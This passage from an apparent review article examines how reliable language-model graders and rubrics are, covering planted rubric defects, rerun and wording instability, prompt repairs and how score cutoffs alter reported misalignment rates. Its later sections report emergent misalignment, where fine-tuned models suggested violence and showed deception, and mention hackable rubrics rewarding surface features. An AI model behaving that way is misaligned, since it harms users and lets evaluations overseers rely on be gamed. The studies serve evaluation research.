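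Another measure is the rank correlation between a rubric's weights and the panel's votes. It is undefined for 12 of the 60 rubrics, because the panel gave every criterion in them the same ratio. Across the other 48 it averaged +0.195, a weak relationship, and it was negative in the 10 rubrics mentioned earlier. The experts may have assigned points carelessly in those 10, or GPT-5.5 may be wrong about what matters in their work.

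When the researchers planted bad weights by moving points away from the essential criteria, retention rose from 0.956 to 0.996 at the highest dose, and the correlation fell from +0.19 to −0.52 at the lowest dose. This result is close to circular, because the panel votes that define both measures also determined which weights to cut. The results for the 17 original signals are more informative. Sixteen did not change at all, and the one that did is the only one whose formula uses weights, so a check of a rubric's wording can miss bad weights completely.

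### Effects on grades

Aich and colleagues measured signals of rubric quality but did not use the damaged rubrics to grade answers or train models. They name training as the next experiment. A defect may change a quality signal without changing the grades, or the reverse.

A planted change affects a grade only if the grader follows the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations and used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to reverse the meaning of the criterion for each one. The study checked the reversals by hand and left the answers unchanged. A grader that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict nearly every time. The tested grader did so for 16.8% of the answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those written by a Llama model. A grader this unresponsive would hide most rubric defects, because it would give much the same grades with a good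 rubric as with a defective one. The result covers only one grader, and a more capable one might follow the reversed criteria far more often.

Other graders do respond to rubrics, and a bad rubric can be worse than none. Shen and colleagues tested this on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a larger set of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the grader chose the correct or preferred answer. The same model wrote the rubrics and did the grading.

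| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

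Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in each of the four comparisons. With 350 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is about 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's fall from 55.6% to 42.9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause is less clear, because two things changed at once. Without a rubric, the grader picked an answer directly. With one, it checked each answer against each criterion, and the answer with the higher total won. A tie had no winner, which may be why accuracy fell below the 50% expected by chance. If a fifth of the pairs tied and counted as errors, an accuracy of 54% on the rest would give 43% overall. Generic criteria that both answers meet would produce many such ties. In that case, the rubrics would have failed by not separating the answers, rather than by misleading the grader.

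Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, avoid this problem by having the grader compare the two answers both with and without a rubric. They trained two 8-billion-parameter graders and tested them on pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. A rubric picked at random made little difference. On 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric, the bad rubrics lowered one grader's accuracy from 50.3% to 39.6% and the other's from 61.0% to 49.3%, while the good ones raised accuracy to 58.5% and 74.7%. However, GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics into good and bad partly by how well they distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. Rubrics chosen that way were likely to help or hurt accuracy, so the experiment shows that graders follow rubrics but gives a poor estimate of how much harm an ordinary bad rubric does.

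Shen and colleagues' refinement method shows more about particular defects. It starts with rubrics written after seeing eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of those answers meet. It drops criteria that repeat others or that score a weak model's answer above a strong model's. The final step changes only the weights, giving less to criteria whose scores rise and fall together, so it is the closest thing here to a test of overlap alone. This step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on PPE from 71.2% to 73.7%. PPE has about 10,200 pairs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Overlap therefore seems to make real verdicts somewhat less accurate, though the effect is much smaller than the gap between the worst and best rubrics in the table.

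Part of that gap may have little to do with rubric design. The sample answers came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics after seeing only its own samples, the full method reached 62.3% on JudgeBench instead of 73.3%. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and a model that has seen a stronger model's solution may copy it into the rubric's criteria.

### Damage planted in answers

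Some researchers damage the answers and leave the rubric unchanged. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, did this with the benchmarks HealthBench and WildBench, the second of which covers general user questions. They took answers with known scores and damaged a growing share of the sentences in three ways: reversing their meaning, deleting them at random, and adding irrelevant text. If a benchmark measures quality, each kind of damage should lower the score.

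Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered the score sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If those slopes are on a scale from 0 to 1, reversing a tenth of the sentences would lower an answer's score by about 0.04 on HealthBench and 0.06 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. The researchers often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

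This weak response is expected from the scoring formula, because most criteria are met when an answer contains particular content, and padding removes none of it. In the example rubric, adding a page of football results to answer A would break only the length limit, lowering the score from 0.70 to 0.60. Without the length criterion, the score would not change. Insensitivity to padding is therefore a sign that a criterion is missing, though some rubric writers may have left it out on purpose.

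*RubricAtlas* (2026) tests deletion more precisely, using 30 long research reports written by AI agents. The researchers removed every passage that answered one question and had two graders score the whole report again. The score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one grader and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions that shared no deleted passage changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the same grader rescored an unchanged report, so the larger drop can be attributed to the missing content. Adding 40% irrelevant text had no detectable effect, although with 30 reports the test could only rule out effects larger than about 3 points.

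These tests check the rubric and the grader together. If a damaged answer keeps its score, the rubric may lack a criterion or the grader may have missed the damage, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Why natural defects may behave differently

Planting a known defect in a rubric makes it possible to establish cause. The damaged rubric and the original differ only in the planted change, so any difference in their results beyond the variation between reruns comes from that change. These experiments show that a defect can affect results, but not how common the defect is or how large its effect would be in a rubric that nobody has deliberately damaged.

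Planted defects also tend to be cruder than natural ones. Hackability was the easiest defect to detect in the planting experiment, where a model had been told to replace the real requirement with a surface feature. But when Qi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to find failure modes in 50 existing rubrics, neither model correctly identified a single hackable one. The contrast is striking even though there were few cases to find. Experts had found hackability in none of the human-written rubrics they labelled and in 13% of the model-written ones.

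The direction of an effect can also depend on the benchmark. When Dixit and Hosseini split all the compound criteria to repair a defect already present in the rubrics, average scores fell on HealthBench Professional but rose for most models on MentalHealthBench, a set of mental-health conversations. The results differ because 53% of the "at least one of" criteria in MentalHealthBench are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. An answer that has one of several listed faults receives the full penalty before the split and only part of it afterwards.

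Natural defects also occur together. Qi and colleagues looked for their eight failure modes in model-written rubrics for which they had human preferences. They found an average of 3.66 in rubrics whose graders disagreed with those preferences and 3.15 in the others. The correlation between the number of failure modes and disagreement is weak (0.16), and it can't show which defects caused the disagreement.

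The effects of single defects also cannot simply be added up. The table below combines two defects in the example rubric: swapping the weights of the warning and length criteria, and including the warning criterion three times.

| Version of the rubric | Answer A | Answer B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Weights swapped | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Warning included three times | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
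| Both defects | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Separately, the swap reduces answer B's lead by 0.40 and the repetition increases it by 0.30, so adding the two effects would predict a lead of 0.10. With both defects present, the answers tie. If an editor then removed the repeated criteria but missed the swapped weights, answer A would lead by 0.20, making the rubric worse than before the repair.

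## Experiments that reword or rearrange the grading instructions

Some experiments change a rubric's wording, order or layout but try to keep its requirements the same, whereas a planted defect changes the requirements. If the requirements stay the same, a reliable grader should return the same verdicts. But graders also change their verdicts when the input is identical, so researchers first have to measure how often that happens.

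### Rerun variation

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better, repeating the question 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate, the share of runs that disagreed with the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median flip rate was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, while each grader had eight tasks above 20%. One task reached 56%. A rate above 50% was possible because the graders could also declare a tie.

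These figures probably overstate ordinary rerun variation. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good (averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10), so the graders had little reason to prefer either one. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the flips are due to position bias. Lowering the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) from 1 to 0 cut the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Some of the remaining flips may also come from the changing order.

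Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, removed that complication by keeping the order fixed in the main experiment. Four graders from Google and Anthropic each judged the answers of ten models on three benchmarks ten times at temperature 0. Verdicts still changed between runs, with flip rates ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects this happens because cloud servers process many users' requests together and can round numbers differently from run to run, but didn't test this.

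The two studies define the flip rate differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs whose verdicts differ. If a grader prefers answer A in nine runs out of ten, its flip rate is 10% by Yagubyan's definition and 20% by Ayyagari's, because 9 of the 45 pairs have different verdicts.

How often a grader's verdict changes between reruns also depends on the answers being compared. In a pilot that compared two Gemini models of the same generation, Haiku's flip rate was 2.9%, about 20 times its rate on the same benchmark in the main experiment, where every answer was compared with one from an old version of GPT-4. The main experiment's comparisons were probably more lopsided, which may explain the difference, but Ayyagari also changed how the grader reported its verdict between the two experiments. A flip rate measured on one set of answers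 is therefore a poor baseline for another.

Changes in individual verdicts often cancel out in a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, but ranked the same models in the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet graders, pairs of runs differed about half the time on which models belonged in the top three or top five.

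### Rewording an instruction

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the tasks, with 20 runs per prompt. The most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of task and grader. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so chance might explain one of the five. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference.

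*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) isolates the effect of wording more carefully, with 880 items and 25 graders. Each item comes with two short instructions intended to mean the same thing, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". The grader answers each instruction twice. *JudgeSense* measures the effect of rewording as the agreement between the grader's answers to the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on an identical prompt.

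A little algebra shows how this measure behaves. Let p be the probability of each possible verdict under one wording and q its probability under the other, and sum over the verdicts:

agreement between wordings = Σpq

agreement with itself, averaged over the wordings = ½(Σp² + Σq²)

difference = −½Σ(p − q)²

Suppose a grader marks an answer as meeting a criterion in 90% of runs under one wording and 60% under another. Two runs give the same verdict 58% of the time when their wordings differ and 67% of the time, on average, when they share a wording, so rewording lowers agreement by 9 points. If a grader with no randomness instead changes its verdict from met to unmet on 30% of answers when the wording changes, its rate of "met" verdicts also falls by 30 points, but agreement falls by 30 points rather than 9.

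Randomness can therefore hide sensitivity to wording. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where a grader agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, which excludes 11 of 98 combinations of grader and task. They saw randomness hide this sensitivity when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that sent it items in batches of 50. Its agreement with itself on one task fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, a drop that on its own would wrongly suggest the grader had become steadier.

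The formula also shows that the expected difference is below zero whenever the wording has any effect, so with enough data almost any pair of wordings would give a statistically significant result. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested whether the average drop exceeded 2 points, a threshold they set after seeing the first grader's results. They also treated graders from the same company as related, because 7 of the 25 came from one company.

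| Task | Possible verdicts | Average cost of rewording | Shown to exceed 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Judge whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Choose the response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points | No |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points | No |

Much of the large effect on summaries comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the effect fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changes on the full scale were also only one point. This doesn't prove that a grader's judgments are steadier on yes-or-no criteria, since it can move from a confident yes to a hesitant one without changing its recorded verdict.

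Larger graders weren't reliably less sensitive to wording. Among three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, the largest lost the most agreement on choosing passages and the middle one lost the least. The graders tested were mostly small and medium-sized and included no OpenAI models, so the results provide little evidence about the largest models. The instructions were also only a line or two long, and a detailed rubric might leave a grader less room for interpretation.

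### Faults in JudgeSense itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark after review. They had written its 75 items into the program code but described them as taken from existing benchmarks. In every pairwise item the correct answer came first, so a grader that always chose the first answer looked perfect. One instruction about factual errors also reversed the meaning of yes and no, so a grader that answered both wordings correctly counted as inconsistent. The researchers recognized that this instruction was at fault because it produced nearly the same rate of apparent flips in every grader.

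Their rebuilt version had new faults, which they later corrected:

- The program assigned pairs of instructions in step with the correct and incorrect statements, so the choice of wording gave away the answer.
- Some responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, and a grader that judged them consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.
- To stop longer responses from winning too often, the researchers removed some items from one group. That left annotators unanimous on 16% of the items in one group and 54% in the other, so a grader that was good at close calls would have seemed biased about length.

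The ordinary checks missed all of these. The researchers found them by asking how well a method with no understanding of the task would score, and whether anything in the data predicted the answer.

Nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment. Several models all judged that they do, but those models had consulted the program that generated the pairs, so the researchers disregarded the result. If two wordings differ slightly in meaning, a grader may be right to change its verdict. This problem affects every paraphrase study, and it's worse for long rubrics, where a synonym can easily make a requirement stricter.

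### Estimating reliability with exam theory

Agreement rates mix the behavior of the grader with the difficulty of the texts. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here each graded text takes the place of a student and has a hidden quality, θ. Each version of the grading prompt takes the place of an exam question. The probability that a text scores at least k is

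P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where βₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the score responds to quality. Every version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but θ stays the same for a given text. The researchers fitted this model to scores from seven graders under four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

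The researchers then calculated prompt consistency and marginal reliability. Texts that receive the same score should have similar hidden quality, and prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality within each score varies between versions of the prompt. A variation below 10% counts as acceptable. Marginal reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that comes from differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and it should be at least 0.7. No grader met both standards on every criterion.

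Choi and colleagues then changed the prompts for rating dialogues. Fuller instructions mostly made grades steadier across versions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the two Qwen and two Llama graders, the variation fell in 22 of 30 combinations of grader and criterion. It rose in several others, including Llama 4 Scout's ratings of naturalness (from 33% to 44%). Marginal reliability responded more to the rating scale. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash rating coherence:

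| Prompt | Variation across versions | Marginal reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3-point scale | 27% | 0.79 |
| Fuller instructions, 3-point scale | 20% | 0.78 |
| Original, 5-point scale | 20% | 0.90 |
| Original, 7-point scale | 49% | 0.87 |

This result is compatible with JudgeSense, where the five-point scale was the least stable. A longer scale lowers exact agreement because the grader has more neighboring scores to choose between, but it also records more about each text, which makes the estimate of quality more precise. Some of the gain in marginal reliability would therefore appear even if the grader's judgment were no better. The study also tested only small edits, so it doesn't show how a grader would respond to a fully rewritten rubric.

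### Grading criteria together or separately

A grader that receives the whole rubric in one call may judge a criterion differently because of the other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. The researchers graded the same answers twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria in one call, using up to ten criteria per answer.

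The verdicts on HealthBench answers were the same in both modes 88.7% of the time with Qwen3-32B, the largest grader tested, but only 73.3% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B. Random variation between runs can't explain this much disagreement, because every grader gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a prompt with a new random seed.

For Qwen3-32B, all the verdicts on an answer matched in only 36% of cases, but this rate can be low even when most individual verdicts match. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten would match just 30% of the time. Changes in individual scores can also cancel out in the total. In one of the paper's examples, grading three criteria together raised an answer's comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered its factuality score from 3 to 2.

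The shift grew with the number of criteria. On research questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the call and 0.36 points with eight. When the researchers shuffled the criteria, Qwen3-14B gave the same scores on every criterion for only 26% of answers. Adding or moving a criterion may therefore change the scores on other criteria that nobody edited.

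Separate calls prevent this, but they cost more. A rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls, and each call has to process the whole conversation again, which adds up quickly when the grader supplies rewards during training. Separate verdicts also aren't always better. The table gives each grader's agreement with GPT-4.1, a stronger model, on HealthBench criteria:

| Grader | Separate calls | One call |
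|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smallest graders did better with the whole rubric, perhaps because related criteria helped them work out what each one meant. RAND also found that graders did worse when they judged each criterion separately. These differences of a few points show that interference isn't always harmful, but they don't settle which method is more accurate, because GPT-4.1 can be wrong as well.

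### Changing what the prompt contains

Developers who find a fault in a grader usually do more than replace a word with a synonym. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes such a case at a company that used language models to write questions about a customer database and SQL database queries meant to answer them. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether each query matched its question.

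The researchers labelled 234 of these pairs by hand and found 192 good queries and 42 bad ones. GPT-4o-mini had wrongly flagged 77% of the good ones, mostly because it treated only A to D as valid grades. It rejected a query when the preview of its results included other codes, such as "E" and "z", although the question hadn't asked to exclude them.

Liu and colleagues tried four new prompts on the same grader:

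| Prompt | Good queries wrongly flagged | Bad queries missed | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 4% | 71% | 0.32 |
| Explicit rubric | 11% | 58% | 0.33 |
| No preview of the results | 7% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Strict instructions | 7% | 74% | 0.23 |

Every new prompt made the grader flag too rarely instead of too often. Removing the preview gave the highest kappa and corrected 93 of the 98 false flags that came from the invented grading scale. But it still left about 38 errors in the 234 cases, hardly better than the 42 from never flagging anything. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached a kappa of 0.72 with the original prompt, so most of the problem seems to come from the grader model.

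The choice of cases exaggerates the reversal. The researchers drew mainly from queries that the original prompt had flagged, which overrepresented its false flags and underrepresented the bad queries it had missed. On 200 random pairs, the original prompt had a kappa of 0.42. The miss rates for the new prompts are also based on only 42 bad queries. Still, missing more than half of them is a serious fault, and a developer who tracked only false flags would have thought the repair had worked.

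A prompt that helps one model may do little for another. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had three models mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. They varied three parts of the prompt independently, with three options for each, making 27 prompts:

- the marking criteria (none, a summary of the grade boundaries or the full rubric)
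- information about the usual spread of marks (none, the spread alone or the spread with a warning against clustering marks in the middle)
- the method (give a mark directly, assess several qualities first, or choose a grade band and then a mark)

For each model, the researchers then measured how much of the variation in error each part explained. For Gemini 3 Flash, the marking criteria explained 57%, and neither of the other parts had a significant effect. For GPT-5.4, only the method had a significant effect (35%). For Claude Opus 4.6, the method (32%) and the information about marks (24%) both had significant effects. With 27 results per model, these percentages are very uncertain, and the interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 8% to 60%.

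At one university, the typical error ranged from 5.8 marks out of 100 with the best combination of prompt and model to 10.9 with the worst. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. The best combination used Gemini and the worst used Claude, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap is also larger than it would be on new essays, because the researchers picked the best and worst combinations using the same essays they used to measure the errors. The best prompt at that university included the full rubric, while the best one at another university had no marking criteria.

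### Fixing the interpretation in advance

If a grader interprets a rubric afresh for every answer, its interpretation can drift. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent this with a method called RULERS, which has three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, with descriptions of each score and rules about what counts as evidence. The researchers then lock this version and use it unchanged for every text.
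2. The grader marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. Software checks the evidence against the text where it can.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the results to the human scale.

The researchers measured agreement with human scores using a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, RULERS reached 0.71 on a set of student essays, while simply asking for a score reached 0.46. Applying only the third stage, a statistical conversion, to the simple scores raised their kappa to 0.54, about a third of the way to the RULERS result. On a set of summaries, the simple scores reached 0.37 after conversion, close to the 0.40 for RULERS.

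Locking the interpretation seems to help a little. Without it, the weighted kappa fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07. Each drop is small compared with its statistical uncertainty, but the consistent direction is encouraging.

Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the criteria and reworded the rubric, and they report that RULERS's overall agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable across versions. This comparison could miss changes to individual grades, because a new version might move some grades closer to the human scores and others further away while overall agreement stayed the same.

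A locked interpretation can also be wrong. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric may produce a vague checklist. If the checklist fixed the lenient reading of "suitable safety advice" in the example rubric, answer A would score 1.00 on every run. Without the lock, its score might have alternated between 0.70 and 1.00, which would at least have alerted a developer to the ambiguity.

### Why a stable grade can be wrong

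Reruns, paraphrases, shuffled criteria and majority voting can't detect a mistake that a grader makes every time. Yagubyan found that a vote over 11 runs matches the result of 50 runs about 95% of the time, but the 50-run result is only the grader's most common verdict, which can be wrong. If GPT-4o-mini rejects a query in most runs because it applies a grading scale that doesn't exist, the majority vote will reject the query too.

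These experiments are also poorly suited to finding most rubric defects. If a rubric omits a criterion, duplicates one or misplaces weight, a faithful paraphrase will too. Ambiguity is more likely to show up, because two wordings may lead a grader to different interpretations. But an unstable verdict could also come from a borderline answer or a weak grader, so someone has to read the criterion to check whether it is ambiguous.

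Choi and colleagues found that the scores models gave computer-generated images were precise but not valid. Marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, among the highest in the study, but the models' scores had almost no correlation with human scores.

Making a grader more consistent can make it less accurate. The researchers who studied rubric interference trained four graders to give the same verdicts when grading all the criteria in one call as they gave in separate calls. Three of them then agreed slightly more with GPT-4.1 in a single call. For the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the match between the two modes on HealthBench rose from 81.9% to 87.4%, but single-call agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. The training had used the separate verdicts as the standard, and Qwen3-8B's were less accurate than its single-call verdicts to begin with.

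## How the choice of cutoff changes reported results

Even if a grader gives an answer the same score every time, the published result can change, because many studies report only the share of answers on one side of a cutoff. Suppose a grader rates ten answers from model X on a scale from 0 (harmful) to 100 (safe). The lowest five scores are 22, 28, 29, 31 and 34, and the other five are above 60. Model Y also gives ten answers, with scores of 12, 15 and 18 and seven above 60. If scores below the cutoff count as failures, the failure rates are:

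| Cutoff | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 30% |
| 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 35 | 50% | 30% |

A model's failure rate is the share of its scores that fall below the cutoff. Model X looks safer than model Y at a cutoff of 25 and more dangerous at 35, because Y has fewer bad answers but they are worse. One model is worse at every cutoff only if its failure rate is always at least as high as the other's. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the cutoff.

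### The 30/50 rule

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. After training on insecure code, for example, GPT-4o suggested violence as a way to make quick cash.

To measure misalignment, a grader usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence floor excludes garbled text, which can get a low alignment score without expressing anything harmful. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced this rule, and most later studies kept it, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

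Studies that use these cutoffs don't always use the same grading prompt. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, print a long prompt that follows Betley and colleagues. It opens with the writer's worry that the model "might be harmful for humans" and asks the grader to give a number even when unsure, so that harmful cases aren't missed. The grader can also reply CODE (for unrelated program code) or REFUSAL. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same cutoffs with a much shorter prompt, which leaves out the worry, accepts only a number and defines 100 as "perfectly aligned (helpful, safe, ethical)".

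These differences could move scores in both directions. The stated worry may lead a grader to score more harshly. The word "helpful" may lower a harmless refusal's score, and the short prompt has no separate reply for refusals. The paper relies on the coherence floor to remove refusals, but a clearly worded refusal is coherent. The long prompt also describes a coherence of 50 (an answer that is a bit confused or rambling), whereas the short one describes only the ends of the scale. Neither prompt describes an alignment of 30, the cutoff that decides the result, so each grader has to interpret it for itself.

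It isn't clear which prompts Turner and colleagues (2025) used. *Semantic Containment* credits them with the short prompts, but Gupta and colleagues list their work among those with the worried wording. Gupta and colleagues didn't vary the wording in their re-scoring experiments, so those experiments don't show how much it matters.

### Scores exactly on the cutoff

Graders mostly return round numbers, so many scores can fall exactly on a cutoff such as 30. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade answers from a model fine-tuned on legal data. The misalignment rate was 26.87% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42.00% when scores of exactly 30 also counted, because about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30.

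*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports even more clustering. Across 2,100 answers from a misaligned model, the grader used only ten distinct alignment scores, all multiples of five, and gave more than four fifths of the answers either 20 or 30. The reported misalignment rate was 27.7%. Scores of exactly 30 must have been very common, so counting them as misaligned would probably have more than doubled the rate.

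The example rubric has ten points, so it can produce only eleven scores, and an answer's score can fall exactly on the pass mark. Answer A, at 0.70, passes if the pass mark is "at least 0.70" and fails if it is "above 0.70".

One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gives each. If it gives 30 a 60% probability and 20 a 40% probability, the weighted score is 26. With this method, the rate for the legal model was 32.71% whether or not a score of exactly 30 counted. Averaging removes the ties, but the rate would still change if the cutoff moved to 25 or 35.

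The method can also fail without warning. Nadaf's grader generated numbers one digit at a time, so the software would have read a coherence score of 85 as 8, and every answer would have fallen below the coherence floor. Nadaf caught this in a check before the main experiments and used the grader's plain scores instead.

### Moving the cutoff

Several researchers have recalculated their results with other cutoffs, which is easy because the grader doesn't need to run again. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took models that already showed emergent misalignment and trained them to answer related prompts similarly. They compared the rates of emergent misalignment before and after this training. The table gives their results for 75 training runs, based on about 500,000 graded answers.

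| Cutoff | Runs in which misalignment fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 points |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 points |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 points |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 points |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 points |

The direction of the effect hardly depends on the cutoff, but it is about four times as large on average at 40 as at 20. The five cutoffs effectively tested only three rules, because the results were identical at 25 and 30, and again at 35 and 40. These matches suggest that the grader gave almost no scores between 25 and 29 or between 35 and 39.

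Africa and Mani conclude that the training mostly removed borderline answers, which scored between 20 and 40. The larger effect at higher cutoffs doesn't establish this, because a higher cutoff also counts more answers as misaligned before the training. For example, a fall of 6.7 percentage points from 40% would be proportionally smaller than a fall of 1.6 points from 5%.

The stable direction is also weaker evidence than it appears. Misalignment fell in only 72% of the 160 runs in the main analysis, so the 75 runs in the table are a set in which nearly all the results already agreed. Those 75 runs also share 20 starting models, and if chance made a starting model's measured rate too high, every run compared with it would tend to show a fall.

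Domingues and colleagues varied both cutoffs using EMERGE, their benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination. They then recalculated the results for all 15 combinations of coherence floor (30, 50 or 70) and misalignment cutoff (10, 20, 30, 40 or 50).

The ranking of the models barely changed. Its correlation with the ranking under the usual rule never fell below 0.976, the value that results when two adjacent models out of eight swap ranks. The two most affected and two least affected models kept their ranks throughout, and all the swaps were among the four in between, which had nearly equal results.

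The measured effects were fairly stable as well, though they are not plain misalignment rates. EMERGE reports how much of the possible increase in bad behavior took place:

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For seven of the eight models, the standard deviation of the average shift across the 15 combinations was between 3% and 12% of its mean. The eighth model's shift was almost zero, so its percentage means little.

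The shift can stay the same even when the rates change. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, and so does a rise from 30% to 65%, so a looser cutoff could move the results from the first pair of rates to the second without changing the shift.

Still, the change in EMERGE is much smaller than the fourfold change that Africa and Mani found. EMERGE averages over many datasets and behaviors, which smooths out individual jumps. Its rubrics also name a specific behavior and describe scores of 0, 50 and 100, which may leave fewer answers near the cutoff. Domingues and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

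### The coherence floor and the denominator

Raising or lowering the coherence floor changes which answers can count as misaligned, and sometimes which answers are in the denominator. In an extreme case, Nadaf identified a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with a reckless persona, then added it at increasing strength to a model that had received no harmful training.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Misaligned, out of all answers | Misaligned, out of coherent answers |
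|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 45.4% | about 46% |
| 0.50 | 4.7% | 5.4% | 87.4% |

At the higher strength, the model has mostly stopped producing readable text, and most of the readable answers that remain are misaligned. Measuring misalignment against all answers makes the model seem to recover. (The 5.4% can exceed the 4.7% because Nadaf averaged the misalignment rate over prompts first.) The 87.4% isn't a good summary either, since it rests on about 33 of 700 answers, which may be unusual. Readers need the share of coherent answers to interpret either rate.

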